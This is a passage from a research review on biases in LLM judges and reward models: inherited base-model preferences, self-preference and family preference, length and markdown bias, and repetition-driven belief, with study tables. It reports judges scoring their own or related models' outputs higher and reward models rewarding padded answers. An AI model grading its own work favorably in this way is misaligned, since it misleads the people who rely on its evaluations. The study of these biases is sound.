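To rule out differences in the ratings as the cause of the gap, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With roughly 100,000 pairs or more, it became small. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another developer's reward models had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training was designed to preserve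 the base model's ability to generate text.

These training runs are strong evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their base models, because the raters' choices were the same and only the base model changed. They are weaker evidence that reward models prefer familiar text. When a language model gives "love" a high probability as the greatest thing ever, this may reflect opinions in its training text, not just how often the word appears there, and the reward model may have inherited those opinions.

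Single tokens are useful for this kind of study because researchers can score every one, and all the answers are the same length. But a single word such as "love" can't be true or false. An unfamiliar claim can also consist entirely of familiar words. "Day", "year" and "longer" are all common, but the claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there sounds wrong because of how it combines them. Christian and colleagues note that the 2025 study also searched for high-scoring sequences of several tokens and found similar patterns, but those sequences were chosen for their extreme scores, so the search didn't test whether a reward model could tell true statements from false ones.

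### Tests on whole answers

Reward models also favor their own base models when they score full answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) had reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its family slightly higher than other reward models did. Reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project also favored Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on another dataset did.

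In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured the role of likelihood more directly. For each of 4,800 answers, they calculated how much more likely it was under a given language model than under a panel of others, and then correlated this difference with the rewards from five reward models. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value across ten language models, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Some were negative, which means that a reward model tended to give lower rewards to answers more typical of a particular language model.

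This effect is narrower than the one in Zhang and colleagues' formula. Subtracting the panel's likelihood removes most of what is predictable to all the language models and leaves what is specific to one of them. The weak correlations therefore don't imply that α is small. They do suggest that which styles count as familiar differs between reward models, so an answer that gets a lower score from one for being unusual may do better with another.

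Neither study kept the content of the answers the same. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tried to do so by comparing texts in mainstream American English with versions in African American Language, which is much rarer in preference data. They used software to translate prompts and answers from a reward model benchmark. On average, each of the 17 reward models scored the translated answers 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations lower. The models' accuracy in choosing the better of two answers also fell, by an average of 4 percentage points.

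The reward models may have penalized the translations partly for being awkward. In an earlier test of the software, African American Language speakers rated its translations of social media posts only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues therefore also used 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated. On these, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. If reward models generally penalized less common wording, the results should have been more consistent. But most of these texts were tweets, and the reward models scored them without a prompt, which is far from how developers normally use them.

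## Do judges prefer their own writing because it is familiar?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs. Family preference is the same tendency toward outputs from related models, as when one Llama model favors another's. Both could be side effects of a preference for predictable wording. A language model tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text is usually easy for it to predict. The evidence supports part of this explanation, but much of what researchers first measured as self-preference had other causes.

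### Measuring self-preference

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper that first appeared in 2024, borrowed a definition from research on fair automated decisions. Under "equal opportunity", a hiring program should accept the same share of qualified applicants from every group. Here the qualified answer is the one that people preferred, and the two groups are answers that the judge wrote and answers that it didn't:

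self-preference = P(judge picks its own answer, if people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer, if people preferred that one)

A score of 0 means the judge agrees with people equally often in both cases. A judge that always picked its own answer would score 1.

The researchers tested eight judges on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people had already voted for the better answer. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. These are the counts for GPT-4:

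| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 0.945 |
| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 | 0.425 |

GPT-4's self-preference was 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520, the highest among the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also favored their own answers, while three other judges slightly underrated theirs.

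In one typical case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Neither answer was wrong, so this was a difference in style.

The measure has a serious weakness because it treats every human vote as correct. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. If GPT-4 wrote the better answer most of the time, many of the 278 votes against it could be mistakes.

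Suppose that people vote for the worse answer 7% of the time. To produce these totals, GPT-4's answer must be better in about 2,097 pairs, and people will wrongly vote against it in 147 of them. A judge that always picked the better answer would then agree with 99.5% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 47% of the votes against it. Even though this judge had no bias, its self-preference score would be 0.52, the same as GPT-4's.

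### The argument from perplexity

Wataoka and colleagues thought that perplexity causes self-preference because they found that judges favor predictable text whoever wrote it, and that a judge's own text is more predictable to it than other models' text.

To test the first point, they grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity between the two, then counted how often the judge and the human voters picked each answer. Four of the six judges in this test (two versions of Vicuna, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b) favored lower-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity difference, these four were about as likely to pick another model's answer as their own. The second point held for every judge, since each one's own answers had lower perplexity on average.

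The test left out GPT-4, the judge with the most self-preference, because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities. They added some Llama models, whose judgments also tracked the predictability of the text more closely than people's did. But the dataset had no human votes on answers written by those models, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models preferred their own answers.

One of the four judges, Oasst-pythia-12b, doesn't fit the argument. It favored predictable text more than people did, and its own text was predictable to it, but its self-preference score was slightly negative. Something else must have outweighed any advantage its own answers got from being predictable.

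If judges prefer their own writing because it is familiar, the preference should remain when researchers properly control for quality, and it should disappear among equally predictable texts. Telling a judge who wrote a text should make no difference, because that doesn't change how predictable the text is. Later studies have tested all three predictions.

### Deserved and harmful self-preference

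A judge that writes better answers than other models should prefer its own. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated deserved from harmful self-preference with tasks that have checkable answers (math problems, multiple-choice factual questions and short programs). Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers counted a judge's vote for itself as deserved if only its own answer was correct, and harmful if only the other model's was.

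Models that were better at a task picked their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. Most of these choices were justified. On math problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time.

But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong, it still picked that answer 86% of the time in math and 73% of the time on factual questions. These rates are for verdicts given without reasoning first; reasoning lowered them. The 96.6% and the 86% are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose it is right in 960 of 1,000 such pairs and always votes for itself in those. If it also votes for itself in 34 of the other 40, then 960 of its 994 votes for itself, or 96.6%, are correct.

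The judge may choose its own answer because it assesses that answer as correct, so a rate of 86% is not necessarily evidence of strong bias. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may well repeat it while grading. If it wrongly treats Mercury's year as longer than its solar day, it will prefer that answer no matter who wrote it.

In January 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a way to account for this. For each question that a judge had answered wrongly, they found another model that had also answered wrongly. They then measured how likely the judge was to vote for each wrong answer over the same correct one:

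excess self-preference = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

They applied this to the set-ups of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. For tasks without a checkable answer, other LLMs decided which answer was worse. On average, 89.6% of the self-preference measured in the usual way disappeared, leaving 10.4%. About half of the results stopped being statistically significant. Here are some of the results (the third column is the second minus the fourth):

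| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Excess (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 | 145 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, math | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
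| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

Results varied widely around the average. Some large models still showed an excess of about 20 points, while 44% of the experiments showed either no self-preference or the opposite. The strongest models made few mistakes, so their results rest on small samples.

A judge may favor its own wrong answer over another wrong answer because it presumably agrees with its own. When Roytburg and colleagues used only wrong answers that matched the judge's, the results were similar, though noisier. Any excess preference that remains in those cases must come from something other than the final answer, such as the wording or the reasoning.

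The small remainder doesn't rule out a preference for familiar text. The researchers didn't measure perplexity, and their subtraction removes whatever the two wrong answers have in common. If many models make the same mistake in similar words, a judge could vote for it because it is familiar, and the excess would still be zero. The third column may matter more for research than the fourth. On factual questions that Qwen2.5-72B had answered wrongly, it gave another model's wrong answer a 43% chance of beating a correct one.

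### Family preference without an answer key

Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers need another measure of quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used scores from trained annotators. Nine models wrote 5,364 answers and then judged them. The researchers predicted each judge's score from the human score, adjusting for how lenient the judge was, and estimated how much the judge added for its own answers and for those from other models in its family.

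For example, suppose a judge's score is 0.8 times the human score, plus 0.25 if the judge wrote the answer. An answer that people score at 0.5 then gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favored other models from their own families.

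Human scores are an imperfect baseline for measuring self-preference because LLM judges may share preferences that people don't have. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared judges and people on answers in eight Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much. If LLM judges in general score cautious opening sentences higher than people do, a judge that writes such sentences will seem to prefer its own work, even if it scores them just as highly in other models' answers.

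Awuni and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges with one another. They asked, for instance, whether Qwen's answers did better with the Qwen judge than with the Llama, Gemma and Yi judges. All the judges saw the same answers, so neither the quality of the answers nor a taste shared by all the judges could produce a difference. The table gives the average result for each family's answers, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5:

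| Answers from | Same-family judge | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 |

Every family did better with its own judge, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Simply comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers would have been misleading. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than it supported other answers, and the Yi judge showed no such gap, largely because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

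### How much does predictability explain?

No judge in that study scored its own answers, but answers from a judge's own model family were still more predictable to it. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the coefficient for same-family answers fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In an otherwise even match, that lowers the same-family answer's predicted chance of winning from about 57% to 53%.

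Awuni and colleagues warn that the 61% is not a causal share. A third factor, such as a shared way of organizing an explanation, may make answers from a judge's own model family more predictable to the judge and also lead it to rate them higher. The true share could also be higher than 61%, because they measured predictability from only the opening of each answer, and controlling for a rough measure tends to remove too little of the effect.

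In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (April 2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins found self-preference even among highly predictable outputs. Their judges checked each output against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a program passes a particular test. The researchers measured how often a judge wrongly marked failed criteria as met. They divided this rate for the judge's own outputs by the average rate for unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio above 1 means self-preference.

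They then sorted the outputs by their perplexity to each judge and calculated the ratio for the most predictable quarter. It was 1.48 for programs (LiveCodeBench), 1.03 for medical conversations (HealthBench) and 0.94 for following precise instructions (IFEval). The last is not statistically different from 1. The other three quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative, which supports the claim that a model's own text is predictable to it.

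| Study | Text that the judge might favor | How the study handled predictability | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wataoka and colleagues | Its own chat answers | Grouped pairs by difference in perplexity | Little, for four of six judges |
| Awuni and colleagues | Its family's answers to open-ended prompts | Added log-likelihood to a statistical model | 39% of the coefficient |
| Pombal and colleagues | Its own programs, medical answers and instruction-following | Used only the most predictable quarter of outputs | Ratios of 1.48, 1.03 and 0.94 |

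These findings conflict less than they seem to. The first two studies used mostly open-ended questions, where style can decide which answer wins. The judge's understanding of the problem matters more for programs, because a program either passes a test or fails it. A model that misreads a problem while writing a program may misread it again while grading, and perplexity won't measure that.

The low ratio on IFEval has a simpler explanation. Eight of the nine judges in the perplexity test wrongly passed more than 70% of their own failures there and were nearly as lenient with other models, which left little room for a ratio far above 1.

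A quarter of all outputs is also a broad group, and a judge's own outputs may still be more predictable than the others in it. Some of the 1.48 could therefore come from familiarity.

The perplexity test also left out GPT-5, which had by far the most self-preference on programs. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models, a ratio of 20. A strong model's bugs may be harder to spot, which could explain part of the difference. But when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with three other strong models, using only tests that both models failed, the ratios were still about 5 to 12. Two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs, so GPT-5 may have missed its own kind of mistake and caught the others.

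### Do judges recognize their own work?

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed a rival explanation, that judges favor their own writing because they recognize it. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2024 study found a linear correlation between how well judges recognized their own outputs and how strongly they preferred them.

The evidence came from news summaries. Roytburg and colleagues later repeated that set-up with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges. Both voted for other models' worse summaries more often than for their own worse summaries, so there was no excess self-preference for self-recognition to explain. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and a different way of judging quality might have changed the result.

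Pombal and colleagues found better evidence that recognition contributes to self-preference. They asked nine judges whether each output was their own. On programs, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly recognized as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. The gap was smaller for medical conversations (1.01 against 0.78) and for following instructions (1.16 against 1.09). But a judge may claim a program as its own because the program looks correct, and it would pass such a program regardless of who it thought wrote it.

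Recognition and familiarity are hard to separate because a judge might recognize its own text by how predictable it is. Replacing words with synonyms, as Mahbub and Feng did, could weaken both. A cleaner test keeps the text the same and changes what the judge is told about the author.

### Changing only the author label

In August 2026, Chae, Kim and colleagues ran this test with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. No judge could favor its own wording, because every selection came from the same prewritten list. The choices still differed by model. A simple classifier that guessed which of the ten models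 had made each selection was right 50.7% of the time.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. After the researchers adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were, the average advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they dropped two judges that gave almost every selection similar scores. The effect varied considerably between judges, so an average near zero doesn't mean every judge was neutral.

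The researchers then told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made it. Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher when they were labeled as the judge's own than when they were labeled as another model's, while the true author made a difference of only 0.02. All ten judges favored selections labeled as their own. Six raised scores for these selections and lowered scores for those labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for its supposed own selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those attributed to another model.

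Labels also affected scores for full research proposals, which were rated on a 10-point scale. Telling a judge that a proposal was its own raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Perplexity can't explain the label effect, because the text was identical. Chae and colleagues also take the lack of self-preference without labels as evidence against familiarity, but this is weaker evidence. They didn't measure perplexity, and a list of ingredients that a model tends to choose won't necessarily have low perplexity for that model. If familiar wording causes self-preference, removing differences in wording should make it disappear, which is what happened.

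Most evaluations don't tell the judge who wrote an answer, so the label effect matters mainly in systems that do, such as when a model reviews and revises its own draft. Real model names may have a separate effect. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with three commercial judges in which the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. As a result, Claude seemed to prefer its own work and Gemini seemed to dislike its own, but both may have been responding to the reputations of the names.

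## Longer answers and higher scores

Length bias means that a judge or reward model gives a longer answer a higher score even though it is no better. This is different from a preference for familiar claims or wording, because an answer of any length can set out a new idea or repeat a cliché. But the two can easily be confused in an experiment if the familiar answers happen to be longer.

When researchers know which answer is correct, they can measure length bias with a subtraction, which *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines as

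length bias = accuracy when the correct answer is longer − accuracy when the correct answer is shorter

A positive result means that the judge favors long answers, and a negative one means that it favors short ones.

### The first measurements

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested LLM judges by padding 23 answers that each contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase the list items without adding information, then put the rephrased items in front of the originals, so each list made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2 of 23 (8.7%).

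GPT-4 had written the padding itself, so any preference for its own wording should have pushed it toward the padded answer. That makes its result more impressive than it looks. But the test was small, and few real answers are so blatantly repetitive.

Reward models of the time also tended to give longer answers higher scores. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between reward and length on three preference datasets. They then trained language models with these rewards and compared outputs of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 98% of the improvement came from longer answers. On the other two datasets, length accounted for 47% and 73% of the improvement.

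The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Models trained this way beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained with the real reward models. LLM judges decided these comparisons and may also have favored longer answers, but they didn't choose on length alone. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time.

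*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces part of the cause to the training data, where the answers raters prefer tend to be longer. It also describes a newer cause in rewards based on lists of yes-or-no criteria, the kind of grading in which Pombal and colleagues found self-preference. In one such system, criteria that require an answer to include something carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these criteria but did no better on criteria that require an answer to leave something out.

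### Newer judges disagree about padding

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six judges from 2024 on 500 pairs of answers to math and science questions. They had an LLM lengthen one answer without adding content and checked whether the verdict changed. It changed in 2.3% of cases for GPT-4o and 11.6% for Qwen2, with the other judges in between. Judges also changed up to 3% of their verdicts when given the same pair twice, so padding itself explains changes in about 2% to 11% of cases. In a further test, some judges favored very long answers and others penalized them.

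*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured whether judges prefer longer or shorter answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, adding elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair of original and expanded answers a tie. Soumik subtracted the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the shorter answer from the share in which it preferred the longer one. The paper made the same kind of comparison for pairs with identical content, one in markdown (headings, bold text and bullet points) and one in plain prose.

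| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges clearly favored padding. Claude's −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs and could easily be chance. A Gemini model wrote the expansions, so the two Gemini judges may also have been responding to their own family's prose, but this can't explain Llama's result. All five judges favored longer answers when the extra length was useful. When they compared 25 complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length, they chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time.

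Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, choosing it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators who looked at 30 of the pairs chose it only 57% of the time on average. Markdown is the customary format for chatbot answers, so the judges may have preferred it because it was familiar, although Soumik didn't test whether they found it more predictable. In studies of ordinary answers, the longer answer often has more headings and bullet points, so an apparent preference for length may be partly a preference for the usual layout.

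### A near-zero result and a large one

The largest recent study found almost no length bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They conclude that length bias has fallen substantially since 2023, but warn that they used only one judging prompt.

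The true figure may be higher, for two reasons. First, the study didn't hold quality fixed. The judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the pairs in which people had a preference. If people tend to prefer fuller answers, judges that agree with them should show a positive correlation even without bias.

Second, the correlations are surprisingly close to zero. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would often produce a correlation of about 0.02 (one divided by the square root of 2,391), yet all 21 were about half that or less. The judges saw the same pairs, so their results aren't independent. Still, something in the calculation may have canceled a real effect, perhaps when the researchers combined the verdicts from showing each pair in both orders.

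Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Two of their four judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, were also in Norman and colleagues' study. The judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. They chose the longer summary in 74% of decided comparisons, and the correlation between length and verdict was about 0.25. Winning summaries were only 13 to 14 words longer on average.

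When the researchers then made the summarizing models keep to a tenth of each article's length, the longer summary won 57% of the time and the correlation fell to 0.16. They had no labels for correctness or quality, but a summary with 13 extra words probably covers more of the article, so the longer summaries presumably deserved part of their earlier 74% win rate. This extra coverage may be why length mattered more here than in chat, where extra words often add nothing.

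*AudioJudge* (2025) controlled for quality by using only pairs of spoken answers that people had rated equally good. All the audio models it tested as judges preferred the longer answer. These ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and the bias barely affected the overall ranking of the models that gave the answers.

### Some reward models now penalize length

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, split a standard set of answer pairs by whether the better answer was longer or shorter. The last column applies the subtraction from the start of this section:

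| Reward model | Accuracy when the better answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Length bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% | 17.2 |
| GRM | 89.9% | 89.3% | 0.6 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 96.7% | 95.7% | 1.0 |

The two accuracy columns cover different questions, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain much of FsfairX's 17-point gap. All three models scored the same two sets, and the other two had almost no gap.

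Fein and colleagues ran a cleaner test, changing only the length of the correct solution and keeping the question and answer the same. For each grade-school math problem, they had Llama 3.1 8B produce a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They counted how often a reward model scored each correct version above the incorrect solution. An unbiased model should do equally well with either version.

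| Reward model | Correct solution wins at normal length | Correct solution wins when padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B (newer) | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they were of similar length, but it chose the correct one when that was much longer. This would look like good judgment in a test where correct answers were usually longer. Padding the correct solutions reduced the newer model's accuracy to little better than chance. Several other recent reward models also penalized padded solutions. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect. A correct but padded solution is worse writing and may deserve a somewhat lower reward than a concise one, but not a lower reward than a wrong solution.

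Whether a reward model favors longer or shorter answers can also depend on the test. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, had a positive correlation of 0.27 between reward and length across a broad benchmark. That figure combines answers to different prompts, some of which need long answers. When Fein and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, the correlations for the five reward models averaged 0.10 in absolute value. This is far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023, although the two studies used different prompts and methods.

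### How length changes likelihood

Adding words to a text always lowers its total log-likelihood, but it often lowers its perplexity too. The text then becomes less familiar by the first measure and more familiar by the second. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two sentences about the emperor Nero. The last column is calculated as minus the number of tokens times the logarithm of the perplexity.

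| Text | Tokens | Perplexity | Total log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence about how Nero's decisions as emperor often pleased poorer Romans | 17 | 77.3 | −73.9 |
| The same, followed by "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity." | 27 | 60.6 | −110.8 |

The second sentence has a perplexity of 187.9 on its own but only about 40 when it follows the first, because its ten tokens then add just 36.9 to the size of the total log probability.

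Adding useless words also lowers perplexity. When the researchers repeated the last ten tokens of 2,786 texts from Wikipedia, perplexity rose in only 2.4% of them. Average perplexity fell from 412 to 36, though a few extreme texts inflate the first figure. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports that putting a long string of nonsense words in front of a sentence lowered its perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85.

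So length bias can distort a test of familiarity in either direction. A judge that favors long answers may appear to favor predictable wording if the researchers use perplexity, or unpredictable wording if they use total log-likelihood. Ohi and colleagues used total log-likelihood for their BiasScore and still found that judges overrated likely texts. A preference for long texts can't explain that result, because it would have lowered the BiasScores.

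In one theory, unpredictable content helps an answer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits an answer's chance of winning into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), the earlier paper argues that longer answers win mainly because they have more information mass, which it measures with conditional entropy. Roughly, this is how unpredictable the answer's words are given the question, and it is high when an answer is long and hard to predict.

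Raters may like new information but prefer to read it in conventional wording. That would reconcile this result with Zhang and colleagues' positive typicality weight, which implies that raters mark down improbable text.

### What this means for novel work

A preference for long answers can hurt a new result that takes only a line to state. Euler conjectured that it takes at least five positive fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. The conjecture stood for almost two centuries, until 1966, but one line refutes it:

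27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

A grader with a strong length bias might score three paragraphs on why Euler was probably right above a short counterexample, unless it does the arithmetic. The risk is therefore greatest for short arguments that the grader can't easily check, which include many new ones.

A preference for longer answers can also help an unfamiliar claim that needs a long explanation. "Mercury is the planet nearest the Sun" needs no defense, but a convincing case that Mercury's solar day is longer than its year has to define a solar day and explain why three rotations over two orbits produce only one sunrise. Llama 3.3 70B, which favored padding, might reward the extra text, while AllenAI-Llama-8B might penalize it even though the explanation is necessary.

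Extra text can also raise the score of an unfamiliar claim that is false. Shinoda and colleagues show two answers to the question of why leaves change color in autumn. The short one correctly explains that chlorophyll fades and reveals other pigments. The long one, with bold text and several paragraphs, adds a fictitious "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the long answer slightly higher, at −3.031 compared with −3.047 for the short one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply a 50.4% chance that a rater would prefer the false answer.

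## Does repetition make a model treat a claim as true?

A claim can also be familiar because many people have made it, regardless of the wording, style or length of the answer. People tend to find a claim truer when they have seen it before, even if it is false. If language models do the same, a judge could accept a common mistake and reject a correct answer that few people have written down.

A claim can be repeated within a prompt, for instance when a judge compares ten answers that share a mistake. It can also be repeated thousands of times in the training text, which changes the model itself. A model could be sensitive to one kind of repetition and not the other.

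### The illusory truth effect in people

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate the truth of 60 plausible but obscure statements. One false example, quoted in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. The participants did this three times, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared each time. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, but didn't change for the others. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

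The illusory truth effect has held up well. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) found larger effects in 51 earlier studies, from 0.39 to 0.53 standard deviations depending on the comparison.

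The effect doesn't require repeating the exact words, so it looks like a response to familiar claims and not just to familiar sentences. It was 0.63 when the second statement kept the meaning but changed the wording, and 0.36 when the wording was identical. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only 16 of the 366 estimates involved rewording.

The effect of repetition on belief depended on how people first encountered the statements. It was 0.42 when they first did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statements were, but only 0.10 when they first judged whether the statements were true. When the first encounter included a sign that the statement was false, the effect reversed to −0.18. So repeating a claim to refute it may not make people believe it, although a simple "false" label had no reliable effect.

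The usual explanation is fluency, or how easy something feels to process. Hassan and Barber (2021) explain in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that fluent claims are often true in everyday life, so people learn to use fluency as a sign of truth. Repetition makes false claims fluent too. In their experiments, people saw trivia statements up to 27 times, and the more often they saw a statement, the truer it seemed. Other sources of fluency have a similar effect. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, a claim seems truer when its color makes it easier to read. A newer, compatible theory is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the concepts in a claim.

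Predictability is the closest thing a language model has to fluency. A sentence is usually easier for a model to predict if it has already appeared in the prompt or was common in the training text. But the model can still label an easily predicted sentence false.

### Repeating a claim in the prompt

The first direct test used GPT-3, in the version called text-davinci-003. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants. Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance, and then rated another 32, half of which had appeared in the first round. The researchers described the effect of repetition with a straight line:

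r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's average rating when new, r′ is its average rating when repeated, and 3.5 is the middle of the 1-to-6 scale. For truth ratings, the offset was 0.54 for GPT-3 and 0.26 for people. The tilt was negative for both (−0.18 and −0.15), so less believable statements gained more. Under the formula, repetition would raise GPT-3's rating of a statement from 2 to 2.81, but from 5 to only 5.27. Part of the tilt may be due to chance, because a statement with an unusually low average in one set of ratings tends to score closer to the middle in another.

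Repetition didn't raise ratings of interest, sentiment or importance, so GPT-3 wasn't simply giving repeated statements higher numbers on every scale. The effect on truth ratings disappeared, for both GPT-3 and people, when the first rating was also a truth rating. GPT-3 may have just repeated its earlier ratings, because the second prompt listed them.

Newer models don't all behave this way. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, reused the 100 statements with four small models. Each model played a social media user who scrolled through five feeds of four posts and could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. One post appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones:

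| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
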